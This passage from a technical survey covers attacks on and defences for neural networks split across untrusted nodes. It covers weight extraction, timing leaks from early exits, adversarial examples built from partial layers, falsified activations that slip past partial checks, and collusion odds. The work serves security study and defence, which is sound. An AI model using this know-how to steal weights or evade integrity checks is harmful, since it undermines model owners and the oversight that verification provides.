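| 1 token | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 tokens | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
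| 8 tokens | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Attention nodes need extra protection because they receive data about two sets of tokens. Cascade divides each set among more attention nodes. With eight compute nodes and runs of eight tokens, splitting each set into four lowered the attack's score at an attention node to 0.24, close to the 0.22 at a compute node.

These scores come from particular attacks, and Thomas and colleagues don't prove that their approach is secure. They chose it for speed. A pass of 128 tokens through the small model BERT-Base took 0.74 seconds with eight compute nodes, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection and 34 seconds with Puma, a cryptographic system.

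Longer runs lower the average score but give each operator longer pieces of the original text. A full name or a telephone number may fit within eight tokens, and the node that holds that run can read it exactly. If the prompt is eight tokens or fewer, the first compute node receives all of it.

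## Learning the parameters or the prediction from one node

Some operators want the network more than the private picture it classifies. A working copy would let a competitor offer the same service without paying for the training, and would help an attacker prepare inputs that fool the original. Other operators want only the network's prediction for someone else, such as a diagnosis.

### What a partial copy can do

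The toy network has 16 weights, and each node in the earlier examples holds eight of them. Node A has all of layer 1, node B has all of layer 2, and node P has half of each.

A's operator can compute the four hidden numbers for a new input but can't classify them. B's operator can classify hidden numbers but can't compute them from a new input. P's operator can run a new input through both layers, but with only two of the four hidden units. When the input is two different positive numbers, the full network always chooses the first class, but P's half always chooses the second.

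The value of a partial copy therefore depends on how easily the operator can replace the missing weights. The operator may be able to calculate them from the data that passes through the node, or take substitutes from a public model.

### Calculating the missing weights

Suppose P and Q split both layers of the toy network, and both receive each layer's complete output. P's operator doesn't know the weights of Q's hidden units but sees their outputs.

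| Input | h₂ | h₄ | Class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | (6, 5) |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | (9, 7) |

If the weights of h₄ are a and b, then 2a + b = 1 and 3a + b = 2, so a = 1 and b = −1. The same method gives the weights of h₂, and the class scores then give Q's weights in layer 2. After two inferences requested by other people, P's operator has the whole network without having submitted a query.

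*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in systems that hide some layers inside protected hardware. An attacker who sees the inputs and outputs of one hidden convolutional layer can solve a linear equation for its weights. If several layers lie between the visible points, the attacker can use the input-output pairs to train a substitute for those layers.

Under tensor parallelism, a node sees the input and output of every half-block of a language model. Recovering the weights of a linear layer with 4,096 inputs takes at least 4,096 independent input-output pairs, and each token supplies one. The half-blocks are not linear, so the node's operator would have to train a substitute, which would take more pairs. The substitute could replace all the other nodes at once, because only the sum of their outputs matters.

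The middle node in a layer-wise chain is in a weaker position because it receives a₃ and sends a₆, so it never has both the input and the output of another node's layers. To get both, its operator would have to become a customer. They could then use pairs of x and the resulting a₃ as examples for imitating the first three layers, and pairs of a₆ and the returned prediction for imitating the last three.

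Dividing every layer can thus expose more of the model than giving each node whole layers, even when each node stores the same number of weights. This doesn't apply if a trusted device merges the results and returns only slices, because P would then never learn h₂ or h₄.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

Owners of private classifiers often fine-tune a public network, meaning they train it further on their own data. A node's operator can download the same public network and use its parts in place of the parts of the classifier they don't have.

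*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on devices whose owner is the attacker. Many devices have a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the owner can't read. Running a whole network there can be 50 times slower, so designers had proposed hiding only the most sensitive part, expecting the rest to be of little use to a thief.

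The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the network's structure and picks a public model with the same one.
2. They copy the exposed weights into it.
3. They submit a few pictures to the victim's network and train the copy on the answers. The number of queries is below 1 percent of the original training set.

The table combines results from the 2023 study and its successor by Li and colleagues, which covers 20 combinations of network and data. The last column gives the copy's accuracy divided by that of an attacker who cannot read any of the private weights and trains the public model on the same kind of queries.

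| Hidden from the attacker | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.57 |
| The last layer | 87.6% | 4.27 |
| The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.10 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.85 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 4.20 |
| The order and true values of the filters | 91.6% | 4.56 |
| The private parts of TEESlice | 31.4% | 1.32 |
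| Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

Hiding a small part of the network was nearly useless on average, with some exceptions. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, hiding the largest 1 percent of weights cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3 percent, close to the 12.1 percent for a fully hidden network. But the same defence left the copy at 82.7 percent accuracy on VGG19, so a designer could not have relied on it.

The multiples also depend on the small number of queries. With many more answers to learn from, the attacker without private weights would have done better, and the exposed weights would have added less.

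### What this means for a node in a split network

These attackers held most of the network, while a node in a three-part chain may hold a third. The 2023 study also measured how much of the computation had to be hidden before the exposed part no longer helped the attacker. For AlexNet, with layers hidden from the output end backwards, this was 39 percent on two image datasets and 100 percent on the other two. A node with only early layers might therefore gain nothing on one task and something useful on another, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict which without running the attack.

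A node also receives activations that this attack didn't use. The node's operator could combine them with the public model and probably do better than an attacker who had only the same weights.

The attack depends on the private network being derived from a public one. If the owner trained it from scratch, the operator has no ready-made substitute for the other nodes' layers.

Partial parameters can also reveal whether a particular picture was in the training data. In the 2023 study, an attacker with all the weights of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 guessed correctly 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Hiding the last layer lowered this only to 65 percent, perhaps because the attacker first built a working copy of the network with a replacement for the hidden layer. Mazzone and colleagues found that late layers revealed the most, and in one of their tests, encrypting a single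 layer during training reduced the leakage by a factor of 17.8.

### Keeping private training out of the exposed part

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so any part the owner exposes contains some information learned from the private data. TEESlice avoids this by dividing the network before training on that data. The public model stays unchanged on the exposed hardware, while the owner trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data and runs them in the protected area. An automatic procedure starts with large slices and shrinks them while the model stays accurate.

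Li and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and about a tenth of the protected computation that other methods needed for the same security. They describe that security as equal to hiding everything, although their average multiple of 1.32 is slightly worse than the one for hiding everything. The same idea could work for a split network, with strangers' nodes running the public part and the source device running the slices. The data passing between them would have to be disguised, or the nodes' operators could use it to work out the slices.

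Other designers disguise the private weights and let exposed hardware compute with them. In these systems for language models, protected hardware reorders or rescales the columns of the weight matrices, or masks them with added numbers. An ordinary graphics card then multiplies by the disguised matrices, while the protected hardware does the small operations and corrects the graphics card's results.

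Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several of these disguises share a weakness. Reordering and rescaling don't change the direction of a column. If a private column (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), it still points almost the same way as a public model's column (1, 0.9), so an attacker can match the two. The masks hide only a few entries or a limited set of directions. Their attack, Collapse, lines up several disguised versions of the model, removes most of the masking and fine-tunes the result on a little data. It produced close copies of models protected by three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO.

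*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents another attack on ArrowCloak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how to recover all the weights, layer by layer, from a system that reuses a fixed set of noise vectors. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows as well as columns. On average, it made stolen copies only as good as those made by an attacker with no exposed weights. However, the group tested it only against the original version of Collapse, and an attacker who knew about the new disguise might adapt.

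### Weights that stop fitting together

In an open network of volunteers, an operator can leave and rejoin under a new name until they have held every part of the model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, estimate the chance of collecting all S parts in T time steps as roughly

(pRT)^S

Here p is the share of all nodes that the attacker controls and R is the number of copies of each part. With p = 0.1 percent and R = 10, the attack becomes likely after about 100 steps. The group at Pluralis Research notes that Petals and similar systems have no defence against it.

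One system keeps changing the weights without changing what the whole model computes. Suppose one node ends by multiplying by 4 and the next begins by multiplying by 3, so the pair multiplies by 12. The first node picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its weight by it, and the second node divides its weight by the same number. The weights become 8 and 1.5, which still give 12. If the next random number is 5, they become 40 and 0.3. An attacker who copied the first node's weight before this second change and the second node's weight after it would have 8 and 0.3, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

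The real system does this with matrices. If V is the last weight matrix of one node and U the first of the next, each step makes the replacements

V → VT, U → T⁻¹U

for a random invertible matrix T, which both nodes then delete. To join pieces from different times, an attacker needs the product of all the matrices used in between. Newcomers have to wait two steps before joining, so nobody can leave and immediately return to collect an adjacent piece. In a transformer, the residual stream ties each node's weights to the changes on both sides. The chance of success falls to about (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T again counts time steps. For the same attacker and eight parts, that is about one in 150 million over 10,000 steps.

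The researchers also gave an attacker every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each taken at a different time. The model assembled from these layers predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Fine-tuning it to a reasonable standard took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to that standard.

If the same text passes through the model at both times, an attacker can solve for the missing matrix more easily, because the two sets of activations differ only by that matrix. For this Llama model, the attacker needs at least 2,048 independent rows of activations. An operator who is also a customer could try to get them by submitting the same prompts twice. Long and colleagues argue that such attempts are impractical and easy to block, but they tested the system only in simulations on a single machine. The system also requires most participants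 to be honest. The researchers acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, it is impossible to inspect them for dangerous behaviour and hard to shut the model down.

### When the weights are already public

If the weights are public, splitting the model doesn't hide its parameters. Withholding the model's name wouldn't help much, since Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker can identify a public base model with standard fingerprinting methods.

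The only parameters still worth hiding are those the owner has changed, such as TEESlice's private slices.

### Estimating the prediction from the middle

The last node computes the prediction, but if the weights are public, a middle node's operator can also get the exact prediction by running the remaining layers.

If the model's weights are private, a node's operator can train their own output layer. They submit inputs as a customer, record the activation each input produces at their node, and fit a small classifier to predict the service's answers from those activations.

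Networks with an extra output layer partway through give an idea of how well a node's operator might predict the result. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, studied one that recognises a person's activity from sensor readings. The extra output layer, placed after the first of four hidden layers, was right about 83 percent of the time. The full network's accuracy was about 91 percent, calculated from the averages they report. The engineers trained the extra output layer together with the rest of the network. An operator attacking from one node can't do that, and so might be less accurate at the same depth.

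An operator can also learn the prediction by submitting a rebuilt copy of the input picture to the service, as Mehrafrooz and colleagues did. Copies made from early-layer data worked best.

At later layers, the trained output layer works better. Liu and colleagues found that deep activations from the same class are similar. This similarity hides the individual picture but makes the class easy to identify. Moving the cut deeper can therefore protect the input while exposing the prediction.

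A node that holds only partial sums gets a biased fragment of the prediction. In the toy network, P's fragment is wrong for every input made of two different positive numbers, but always in the same way, so an operator who had seen even one correct answer could guess the rest. In a real network, an operator could train a classifier on the fragments, as they could on complete activations.

### Early exits

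Designers usually add an extra output layer to a network to save time. If the early prediction is confident enough, the network stops there, and otherwise it continues. In a split system, a sensor may run the first layers and contact a server only when the early prediction isn't confident enough. Anyone who can see whether the sensor sent a message then knows whether the network stopped early, even if the message is encrypted. The server's operator knows this too.

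Whether the network stops early reveals something about the prediction because networks are more confident about some classes than others. In an example from Kannan and colleagues, a speech recogniser stopped early for 61.6 percent of its "on" predictions and 33.4 percent of its "off" predictions. If the two words are equally common, one early stop raises the chance of "on" from 50 to 65 percent. If the recogniser predicts the same word ten times in a row and stops early six times, the chance of "on" is about 81 percent.

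Sensor readings often stay similar for a while, so the researchers had their attacker guess the most common prediction in each block of ten. Over ten tasks, the attacker was right about 1.85 times as often as when the network stopped at random. This attacker learned the pattern of exits from the network and its training data. Attackers who had neither, and trained on a substitute network for a related task, were right 1.56 times as often as with random stopping. In one case, a substitute trained on recordings of spoken digits helped predict a network's answers about handwritten digits.

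The group then ran the activity recogniser on a real microcontroller with an encrypted Bluetooth link. The attacker identified the main prediction in 52 percent of blocks from message timing alone, compared with 12 percent when exits were random.

Sending every activation to the server would close this leak, but on that board it used more than 500 times as much energy as stopping early. Kannan and colleagues propose two defences that use less energy. The first sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, so that inference stops early equally often for every class. This reduced the attacker's success on the microcontroller to 18 percent. But it gives no guarantee, and the attacker inferred every prediction for one deliberately arranged series of clothing pictures.

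The second defence adds chance. Let ρ be the share of inputs that should stop early, and let α, between 0 and 1, control how far confidence influences the decision. The network stops with probability

α + ρ(1 − α) if the first defence would stop, and ρ(1 − α) if it would continue.

With ρ and α both at 0.5, these are 75 and 25 percent. The system lowers α when the same prediction keeps recurring, because repetition helps the attacker. It also limits the number of early stops within a short period. The attacker on the microcontroller did no better against this defence than against random exits. Across the ten tasks, the defence lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary early exits.

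### Later attacks on early exits

In 2024, Akinsanya and Brennan examined six kinds of network that adjust their computation to the input. Measuring response times could make an attacker up to 9.89 times as likely to guess an attribute of someone's input correctly, and the attack also worked over the public internet.

Making an early exit take as long as a full run may not be enough to hide it. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that detects whether a processor has recently used its matrix accelerator, which powers down when idle. The attack identified early exits in an image network with 99.7 percent accuracy, although early exits and full runs took essentially the same time.

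An attacker can also build the leak into the model. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a cloud company that supplies and runs a network but can't read its inputs, activations or outputs. The company trains the network to be confident at one chosen exit only when the input has some private characteristic, and to be unsure about such inputs at every earlier exit. It can then infer the characteristic from the response time.

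The characteristic needn't have anything to do with the network's task, so a network that estimates age could reveal a person's race. Across ten characteristics, the attack flagged 71 percent of the inputs that had the characteristic, and 79 percent of the inputs it flagged had it. The networks lost less than 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, so a customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

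*FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) shows that a single participant in joint training can similarly plant a timing leak in the shared model. Defences that worked against accidental leaks could stop this one only by making the model much less accurate or much slower.

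## Changing the prediction from one node

Some operators want a network to give someone else a wrong answer, so that a security camera misses an intruder or a scan looks healthy. The usual tool is an adversarial example, an input with a change that a person would hardly notice but that makes the network's prediction wrong. Attackers usually find such changes with gradients, but in a split network they lack part of what they need to calculate them. A node's operator can also leave the input unchanged and return false numbers, which requires no gradients.

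### The gradient through every layer

A white-box attacker chooses a loss L that grows as the prediction gets worse, then works out how the loss responds to a small change in each number of the input x. The result, the input gradient, is a product with one factor for each layer and one for the loss:

∇_x L = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₙᵀ ∇_y L

Here ∇_y L is the response of the loss to each number in the prediction. Jᵢ is the Jacobian of layer i, a table of how much each output of the layer changes when each of its inputs changes slightly, and ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns. For a layer that multiplies by Wᵢ and then applies φᵢ,

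Jᵢᵀ = WᵢDᵢ

The diagonal matrix Dᵢ holds the slopes of φᵢ. With ReLU, a slope is 1 where the input to φᵢ was positive and 0 where it was negative. The attacker therefore needs each layer's weights and enough of its activation to work out the slopes.

In the toy network, x = (2, 1) gives the scores (6, 5), so the first class leads by 1. If L = y₂ − y₁, then ∇_y L = (−1, 1). Node B holds layer 2, so its operator can multiply this by that layer's weights to get the gradient for the four hidden numbers, (0, −2, 1, −2). Computing the gradient for the input also requires layer 1's weights, which node A has and B lacks, but A doesn't have the gradient for the hidden numbers. Together, the two operators could compute the input gradient, (−1, 1), which means that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ narrows the lead. At x = (1.6, 1.4), the lead falls to 0.2.

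The operator of a node in the middle of a longer chain lacks the chain-rule factors for the layers before and after it, so the operator can't start backpropagation from the loss or carry it through to the input.

If P and Q split both layers between them, each has a piece of both factors. P's hidden units contribute (1, 1) to the gradient and Q's contribute (−2, 0). P's operator, relying on P's piece alone, would raise both input numbers equally, which would leave the lead unchanged. In a deeper network where four nodes divide ten successive pairs of layers this way, the gradient expands into 4¹⁰ products, about a million, and each node can compute only one of them from its own weights and activations. Some of these products may matter far more than others, so the count doesn't measure safety.

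Asif, Kazmi and colleagues conclude in *SHEATH* that standard gradient attacks can't work from one node under layer-wise splitting, because the node's operator has neither the full model nor the loss and controls only intermediate feature maps. Their argument assumes that the weights are private, since anyone can compute the full gradient for an open model.

A black-box attacker can work without the gradient by repeatedly adjusting an image based on the network's predictions, or by training a substitute network on pairs of inputs and predictions and attacking the substitute. A worker in the middle of a chain receives neither the original input nor the final prediction, so its operator would first have to become a customer to submit inputs and see the predictions.

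### When every device has a full copy

Splitting a network has a clear advantage over installing identical copies of it, as in the phone apps that Zhang and colleagues studied, because anyone who unpacks one copy can get every factor of the gradient from it.

Their defence, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the network. It adds units whose effects cancel out, splits and merges layers, and slightly perturbs the weights. An attacker with the original network still fooled the altered copies 80 percent of the time. An attacker with only one altered copy fooled the others 45.5 percent of the time. Averaged over five attack methods, VeilNN stopped 49 percent of attacks. The altered networks lost 3.3 percent of their accuracy on average.

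Older defences stopped fewer attacks than VeilNN in this setting. Adversarial training, which trains a network on examples of attacks, stopped none of them. A network with randomised layers stopped at most 5.2 percent, and less than 1 percent when the attacker had ten tries. Retraining the network for each user stopped between 30 and 44 percent, depending on the size of the change to the picture, compared with 35 to 57 percent for VeilNN.

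The retraining result also weakens the case for splitting. More than half of the adversarial examples worked on a network with different weights, probably because networks trained on the same data learn similar boundaries between classes. An attacker may therefore need only an imitation of the layers they lack.

The imitation needn't be very accurate. A small change δ to the input changes the loss by about ∇_x L · δ, so the loss rises whenever this dot product is positive. If every pixel mattered equally, an attacker who changed 60 percent of them in the right direction and the rest in the wrong direction would get 20 percent of the effect of a perfect guess. A picture has so many pixels that this may be enough to change the prediction.

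### Attacks that need only the first layers

*Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who can access only the network's early layers. A camera or sensor runs those layers, and a well-protected server runs the rest. The attacker has broken into the device and can read its weights, but the server never sends a prediction back, and the attacker doesn't know the full list of classes. They have a small collection of pictures that the network's owner didn't use for training, including perhaps 50 from one class of their choice.

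The researchers looked for a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that causes errors when added to almost any picture. An attacker can prepare it without knowing which pictures the device will receive.

The attacker can't compute the real loss, so the researchers built a substitute for it. At each early layer, a small classifier learned to tell the chosen class from all the others. If the attacker has k layers and g is the classifier's score at layer k, the gradient becomes

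J₁ᵀ ⋯ Jₖᵀ ∇g

The attacker has access to every factor in this product. A classifier trained on so few pictures can overfit to them, especially at deeper layers, so the method combines the results from several layers.

The table gives the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers under attack. The chosen class was the tench, a fish, and no colour value changed by more than 10 steps out of 255. Without an attack, standard versions of both networks classify more than 70 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

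| Depth of the part the attacker had | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 33.1% | 12.3% |
| 2/4 | 29.0% | 15.3% |
| 3/4 | 29.7% | 14.3% |
| 4/4 | 22.4% | 10.3% |

Rossolini and colleagues report that when the goal was only to cause errors, patterns made with the first quarter of the network often did about as well as those made with the whole model.

The attacker had less control over which wrong answer came out. How often the attacker could force the chosen class depended on the class and on the depth of the early part of the network. The pattern often pushed pictures towards another particular class instead. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants a camera to miss an intruder, but it would to one who needs a specific false diagnosis.

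This attack also depends on the attacker's position, because it requires the weights of the first layers and some way to alter the input. A worker in the middle of a chain has neither. If the source device keeps the first layers and their weights are private, no worker can use the method directly. An app that installs the same first layers on every phone removes that protection. An attacker can then get everything needed to disturb the predictions of all the other phones from a single phone, even though no phone holds the complete network.

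### Attacks that need only the activations

A worker that doesn't hold the first layers may still see their output. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), a companion to *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, considers an attacker who has no weights from either part of the network but can submit pictures and read the activations that the device sends to the server.

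The study describes two ways an attacker could get access to the activations despite encryption. A flaw in the device's protected hardware might leak the activations or their encryption key, but too slowly to leak all the weights. The service might also let its customers handle the activations themselves. The operator of a node in a layer-wise chain already has access to the activations, and can match them to pictures by becoming a customer.

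The attacker trains a substitute network to reproduce both the activations at an intermediate point and the final predictions. The substitute needn't have the same structure as the target. Sending the activation as one long list of numbers doesn't hide its layout, because neighbouring values in a feature map tend to be similar, which creates a pattern that repeats with the width of the map. The researchers recovered the correct width from a batch of 512 activations in every test.

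They then used the substitute to attack three classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images. The substitute used the VGG16 architecture and was trained on 5,000 images that weren't in the target's training data. The table gives success rates for an attack that starts from the substitute and refines each image using the target's outputs.

| Target | Substitute trained on scores | Scores and activations | True labels only | True labels and activations |
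|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | 69.6% | 96.7% | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.7% | 89.1% | 73.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG16 | 63.4% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 88.2% |

Given the activations, a substitute that had never seen the target's predictions did almost as well as one that had. Withholding predictions from a node therefore does little to stop its operator from building a good substitute. The attack in the table still needs the target's predictions at the refining stage, but the researchers also tested one that doesn't. When that attack could change colour values by up to 8 steps out of 255, using activations raised its success rate from 61 to 96 percent.

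Attacks limited to very small changes still succeeded less often. On photographs of house numbers, with a limit of 2 steps, one such attack fooled ResNet-50 in 11 percent of cases without activations and in 15 to 18 percent with them. The substitute also has to be divided at roughly the right depth. When a deep cut in the target was paired with a very shallow one in the substitute, using the activations sometimes made the attack less effective.

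Both Pisa studies gave the attacker whole layers or whole activations. Neither tested a node that receives only slices, so they don't show how much splitting each layer across several nodes would help. In the PrivDFS tests, a third of the channels was enough to rebuild a small photograph almost as well as the complete activation, which suggests that a slice could also be enough to train a useful substitute.

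### Returning false numbers

All the attackers so far changed the input, and the nodes still computed correctly. A malicious node can instead change its own output, and hiding data from it doesn't prevent this. A system can therefore have secrecy, which limits what a node's operator can learn, without integrity, which requires the node's output to be correct.

In the toy network, suppose P and Q each compute a contribution to the class scores. P sends (2, 5) and Q should send (4, 0), for a total of (6, 5). If Q sends (0, 0) instead, the total is (2, 5) and the second class wins. Q's operator can do this without a gradient or any knowledge of x. No adversarial example could produce this result, because no input makes this network prefer the second class, but a node can send numbers that no real input would produce.

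How the engineers split a layer determines how much of its activation one node can corrupt. Under output splitting, a node can falsify only the slice it returns, but under input splitting it contributes to every output and can add an error to any of them. If the nodes' contributions add up to the class scores, a node's operator who knows which score belongs to which class can choose the prediction by adding a large number to that class's score. Keeping the last layer on the source device rules out this method, which is the simplest.

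Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020), in *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, ran an early test of a single dishonest node in a layer-wise chain. They assumed that the nodes at the two ends were honest and that the attacker in between knew only its own layer's weights, the activation it received and the one it sent. They altered one layer at a time in two image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, and measured the accuracy. The ranges in the table cover all the layers of each network.

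| Change to one layer's weights | LeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same number, from 0.6 to 1.4 | 97.9–100% | 84.8–100% |
| Multiply each by a different random number | 89.6–99.9% | 48.3–93.9% |
| Swap the largest and smallest | 50.3–100% | 10.9–100% |
| Reverse every sign | 0–31.3% | 0–36.8% |
| Replace all with random numbers of the same average and spread | 2.4–12.6% | 9.0–16.0% |

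AlexNet makes many mistakes on ImageNet even without interference, so the figures near 100 percent probably measure agreement with the unaltered network.

Multiplying a whole layer by one positive number lowered accuracy only slightly because it changes all the later numbers in roughly the same proportion, so the highest score stays the highest. If node A in the toy network multiplied its output by 0.6, the scores would be (3.6, 3) and the prediction would not change. Reversing the signs in the last layer turns the highest score into the lowest, which explains why accuracy fell to zero there. Reversing the signs in the first layer of AlexNet left accuracy at 36.8 percent.

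The random replacement was destructive in every layer, and a monitor that checked only the average and spread of the weights would miss it. Mohammed and colleagues also designed the attacks to switch on intermittently, so that a node could pass an occasional test. An adversarial picture has to look normal to a person, but people don't look at activations, so an attacker who changes them doesn't need to be subtle as long as the next machine accepts the result.

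An operator can't use crude changes to choose which wrong answer the network gives, because that requires some idea of how the later layers will respond. An operator who has trained their own output layer to estimate predictions from the node's activations already has a rough substitute for those layers, and could probably use it to steer the prediction.

### Checking part of a node's work

SHEATH, the defence that Asif and colleagues published in 2025, has a trusted node check the untrusted one before it. The trusted node receives the same input and holds a few of the untrusted node's filters. It recomputes the feature maps those filters produce, compares them with the ones the untrusted node sent, and treats any difference as tampering.

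The tests mainly used random noise. Recomputing one feature map gave a detection accuracy of 98.6 percent for LeNet, 95.1 percent for a small digit classifier called EdgeCNN and 89.8 percent for MiniVGGNet. Accuracy reached 100 percent with three maps for LeNet, ten for EdgeCNN and seven for MiniVGGNet. Unaltered outputs never raised an alarm, so all the errors were missed attacks.

When the check fails, SHEATH repairs the activation. For an EdgeCNN layer with 64 feature maps, the trusted node recomputed five maps, and a small trained network estimated the other 59 from them. Without interference, EdgeCNN classified 98.9 percent of digits correctly. Strong noise in this layer reduced that to 18.4 percent, and the repair brought it back to 97.6 percent. When the untrusted node reversed the signs of 95 percent of the values, accuracy fell to 4.2 percent, and the repair raised it to 97.4 percent.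 Accuracy after repair didn't depend on the strength of the noise because the repaired activation contains nothing from the untrusted node.

The added running time is harder to judge. In one set of timings, the check added 1.7 milliseconds to a LeNet run of 0.9 seconds and 153 milliseconds to a MiniVGGNet run of 5.3 seconds. In a separate, less favourable comparison, the check took 0.20 seconds and the repair 0.46, while duplicating all of the untrusted node's work took 0.28. The check alone therefore took about a quarter less time than duplication. On these figures, duplication is faster on average when more than about 16 percent of inferences need repair, and it gives exact results where the repair only estimates them.

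A partial check can also miss a careful attacker. Noise scattered over the whole activation is likely to affect the maps that the trusted node recomputes. But if the untrusted node falsifies only ten of the 64 maps, checking one map at random would detect this 16 percent of the time, and checking five would detect it about 59 percent of the time. If the trusted node always recomputes the same five maps and the attacker knows which, the attacker can avoid detection by falsifying only the others.

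The comparison is meaningful only if the trusted node has the correct input, so SHEATH fails when two dishonest nodes are adjacent. The experiments also ran on a single computer, where an honest node and its checker produce identical numbers. Different devices may round differently, so the checker would have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker could hide small changes within that tolerance.

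### Repeating whole inferences

A system can send some of the work to more than one node and compare the answers. Zhou, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Distributed Machine Learning Inference Framework with Byzantine Fault Detection*, use this redundancy to catch Byzantine faults, in which a node may misbehave in any way, including by sending false results. They derive how many inferences are needed to detect an attack for a given amount of extra computation.

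A simple model gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose a checker repeats a random share r of inferences and the node falsifies a share c of them, without knowing which ones the checker will repeat. The chance that the node escapes detection for N inferences is

(1 − rc)ᴺ

If the node cheats 10 percent of the time and the checker repeats 1 percent of the work, it takes about 3,000 inferences to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the cheating. Repeating 10 percent of the work reduces this to about 300.

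These spot checks suit a network of volunteers that can expel a node for cheating, but they offer much less protection for a single important prediction. A node that cheats only on one particular patient's scan has a 1 percent chance of being caught in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second. To protect that scan, the system has to repeat the work every time and compare the answers before anyone acts on them.

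Redundancy can also reduce the privacy that splitting was meant to provide. If the source device repeats the work itself, it needs enough memory and time to run the parts it handed out. If another untrusted node repeats it, a second operator receives the same private activation. When the two nodes disagree, the source device can't tell which result is wrong, so it needs a third node for a majority vote. Each part of the network then has three operators who can try to reconstruct the input.

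## When nodes work together

Most of the attacks so far need only one node. Operators who pool what their nodes observe can learn more, and how much more depends on how the engineers split the network.

### Collusion in a layer-wise chain

In the nine-layer chain, the first node's operator has x and layers 1–3, and the last node's operator has y and layers 7–9. Together they can link a person's input to its prediction. They also have a₃, which the first node sends, and a₆, which the last node receives. These are the input and output of the middle node's layers, so every inference gives the two operators another example for training a substitute for those layers.

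If the operators of two neighbouring nodes collude, they learn a longer stretch of the network. The operators of the first and middle nodes, for example, would together have layers 1–6 and need a substitute only for the last three.

Collusion helps less with reading an input. By the data-processing inequality, a₆ contains no information about x that a₃ lacks, so a later node can't add to what an earlier node can learn about x from the same inference. But collusion can still help when the nodes have served different people. In a volunteer network with several copies of each stage, one operator may hold the private weights of the first layers while another, at a later stage, receives an activation from someone the first operator never served. With those weights, the second operator can run a white-box search for the input that produced the activation.

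Many attackers won't need a partner, since Luo and colleagues could usually read most of a prompt from one node.

### Collusion between holders of slices

Suppose a trusted device merges P's and Q's results in the toy network and returns only a slice to each. P receives x₁, h₁ and h₃, and Q receives x₂, h₂ and h₄. If their operators collude, they have the whole input, the whole activation and all 16 weights.

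With more nodes, each colluding node adds one slice to what the coalition can observe. If eight devices share the face network's 64 first-layer maps, as Baccour and colleagues propose, two colluding operators have 16 maps, which raises the attack's SSIM from 0.27 to 0.66. Four would have 32, as many as one operator in a two-device system.

Collusion can also undo the protection in Cascade. In the ten-token example, the first node's operator would have needed about 136,000 years to find tokens 3 to 6. If the second node holds tokens 3, 4, 9 and 10 and its operator shares them, only tokens 5 and 6 are missing. With a vocabulary of 256,000, that leaves about 66 billion combinations, which would take about 66 seconds to try at the same speed. Thomas and colleagues assume that nodes don't collude, and so does PrivDFS.

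### The chance of a coalition

Suppose a system has eight workers, and each is malicious with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least t of them are malicious is

P(t) = Σ C(8, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from t to 8

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of eight.

| Malicious workers needed | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 5.7% |
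| 3 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.04% |

In a layer-wise chain, one malicious worker is enough to observe a full activation, so the chance that an attacker observes one is 34 percent. If the attacker needs four of eight slices, the chance is 0.04 percent, or about one in 2,700.

The threshold of four is an assumption. Plain slices leak gradually, and how many reveal too much depends on the pictures and the attack. For the faces, two slices of eight maps may reveal too much, which would raise the chance to 5.7 percent. For the cars in the same tests, one slice was enough for a good reconstruction, so splitting the layer that way had no advantage over a layer-wise chain. Splitting a layer also has no advantage under tensor parallelism, because every node receives the full activation after each merge.

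The chance also grows with the number of requests. If the system picks eight new workers at random for each request, the chance of picking a coalition of four at least once in 1,000 requests is about 31 percent.

### One operator with several nodes

The calculation also assumes that workers turn malicious independently. Suppose two operators run four nodes each, and each operator has a 5 percent chance of being malicious. One malicious operator is enough to produce four malicious nodes, so the chance of at least four is 9.75 percent, about 260 times higher than before. The chance of at least one malicious node is the same, so an attack that needs four slices is now as likely to be possible as an attack that needs one.

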